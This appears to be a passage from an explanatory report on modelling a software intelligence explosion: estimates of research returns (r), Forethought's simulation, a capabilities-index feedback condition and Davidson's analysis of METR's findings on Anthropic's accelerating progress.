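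Ho and Whitfill also replaced the paper counts with OpenAI data. The company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about 3 times as efficient each year. With two thirds of the weight on compute, these rates give 0.96 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, which implies an *r* of 0.32 with compute fixed.

These inputs are all fairly poor. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that the transformer took from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's resources misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate. The formula comes from studies of whole economies, where research grows by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that enough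 of them could finish decades of research in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistics on old data would add little, and called for experiments instead.

### Forethought's adjustments and simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses similar data and gets a median *r* of 1.2 by making five adjustments to an estimate for computer vision.

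| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency compared with number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Fewer easy discoveries left by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of Forethought's steps are close to guesses, and its full range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6. Two of the steps explain most of the difference from Ho and Whitfill. Forethought cuts *r* by only a quarter to account for fixed compute, partly on the grounds that the number of near-frontier experiments wasn't growing anyway. If it had cut *r* by two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill did, its median would be about 0.5. Forethought also counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of labor, because a company can use it to train smarter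 researchers as well as run more of them. Making the same adjustment to Ho and Whitfill's figures for fixed compute raises them to between 0.8 and 1.3. Whether *r* is above 1 therefore depends on how much compute matters and how much a more capable researcher adds, and the historical data don't settle either question.

The simulation starts from the scenario the five interviewed researchers considered, in which 30 fast copies replace each employee. Software progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. After that, *r* declines steadily as software approaches its limit, which Forethought estimates is 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates. In the median case, *r* drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. Compute stays fixed, and half of past progress came from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

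Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. These odds are little evidence about whether feedback would keep accelerating progress, because Forethought's range for the initial jump would give almost the same odds if the pace stayed constant afterward.

| Progress after full automation | Chance if the pace stays constant after the jump | Chance in Forethought's simulation |
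|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth in one year | 60% | 57% |
| More than 10 years' worth in one year | 17% | 18% |
| More than 3 years' worth in four months | 21% | 41% |
| More than 10 years' worth in four months | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the simulated runs that speed up and the ones that slow down roughly cancel out, so feedback substantially changes only the chance of a very fast burst. Anyone who doubts the eightfold jump should therefore reject the 60% figure, but doubting that *r* is above 1 isn't a reason to reject it.

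### Measuring the loop with a capabilities index

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to say how many researchers a smarter AI is worth. They ask how much research effort rises for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times x \times 6.5 > 1$$

The first is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The authors set it to 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. The second, *x*, is the proportional rise in research effort per index point. The third is the number of points the index gains when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72. This is about 6.5, equivalent to 4.5 points per doubling. The condition therefore holds if *x* is at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is the authors' threshold.

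Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at 9%, assuming that productivity rose fourfold while Anthropic's best model gained 16 points, though they consider the fourfold figure too high. The 9% figure also covers only the productivity of people, who are just one input to research. If labor and experiment compute have equal weight, 9% more labor per point increases research effort by only a little over 4%.

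The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and the required gain changes a great deal from one to the next if research effort still triples each year:

| Growth in software efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 42% |
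| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | First stage of training, the authors' choice | 15% |
| 10-fold | All of training | 7% |

At tenfold growth, a 9% gain in research effort would be enough. The calculation therefore supports the view that the feedback is getting stronger more than the view that it is still too weak. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

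The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. AI is likely to speed up some parts of model training much more than others, and once those parts need few resources or are near their limits, the rest hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". The acceleration might also cover only some abilities, since the loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms but not at running a business or treating patients. The result could be a partial takeoff, in which AI improves quickly in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and slowly elsewhere.

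Reinvested revenue could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not. AI companies already spend revenue on more chips and data, which help them build better AI and earn more. This loop is slower than the software one because building chips and data centers takes time. Erdil expects a similar loop across the whole economy.

### Davidson's three links

A week after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Davidson responded to two conclusions readers were drawing from it. He thought it was clear that full automation would come sooner, but found the evidence weaker that progress would keep accelerating afterward. He split the feedback into three links and asked what METR's findings implied for each.

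| Link | What METR's findings suggest | How far Davidson moved |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI gives more research labor | A moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labor | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research labor gives more total research effort | The pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute | Stronger, but compute could still limit it later |
| More total research effort gives more capable AI | Some of the gain came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning | A little stronger |

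The loop's strength is the product of its links, so a weak link can offset a strong one. On the steepest reading, Cotra's labor uplift rose by about 12% for each index point Anthropic gained. If half of that carries through to research effort, and effort relates to the index as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the loop's strength is about 0.4, below the 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating. With the other links unchanged, labor uplift would have to rise by roughly 30% per point to reach 1. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the same 12% would give a strength of about 0.8.

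In Davidson's view, anyone who accepts that Anthropic's progress got faster has to raise their estimate of at least one link, even if they doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If AI didn't supply more labor, ordinary research effort must have been producing more than expected. That is less worrying if the extra output came from a new method such as reinforcement learning, because such a method can make progress easier for a year or two and then stop helping, whereas an explosion needs high returns that last. Tadepalli's argument about extra research chips would also weaken the evidence on the middle link.

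Davidson thought the evidence favored continued acceleration but that it "still could go either way". He described himself as less bullish than Lifland and colleagues, who expect the intelligence explosion in 2027. In a revised version published six days later, he still described the shift toward an explosion as moderate.

### What carries over from one-month engineers

The feedback is weaker while people still do part of the research than it would be after full automation. Suppose *r* would be 1.5 with everything automated, but AI supplies only half of the research labor by weight. Doubling the AI half then raises total labor by 41% instead of 100%, so the effective *r* is 0.75. Progress can't keep itself accelerating until AI's weight passes two thirds. A company's gains from AI engineers with a one-month horizon could therefore level off, and an intelligence explosion could still follow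 full automation.

A steep rise in labor uplift before full automation doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Uplift rises as AI takes over more kinds of work, and in Kwa's model it rises most steeply toward the end. Forethought's simulation begins with the jump that comes from taking over the last of the work. Once AI does all the work, labor can grow only through more, faster or smarter AI researchers.

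The rate at which ideas get harder to find should carry over better, because it depends more on the problem than on who is working on it. But one-month engineers will change what is left to find. Forethought points out that if AI just short of full automation already makes progress 10 times as fast, it will have made many of the easy discoveries before full automation arrives. A variant of the simulation that includes this gradual build-up gives a 59% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, and a 32% chance of more than ten. The 32% figure is higher than in the main version, probably because the variant starts earlier, with an *r* of 1.7 and software further from its limits.

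If a tenfold labor uplift does not make compute the bottleneck, a smaller one won't either, but a company running the equivalent of millions of researchers could still be limited by compute. The period METR studied is also an imperfect guide to *r*, because Anthropic's chips and staff were growing throughout it, while *r* describes what happens when compute is fixed.

Companies could narrow the range for *r* before they reach full automation. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for that last category, which grows fastest as AI takes over the work.
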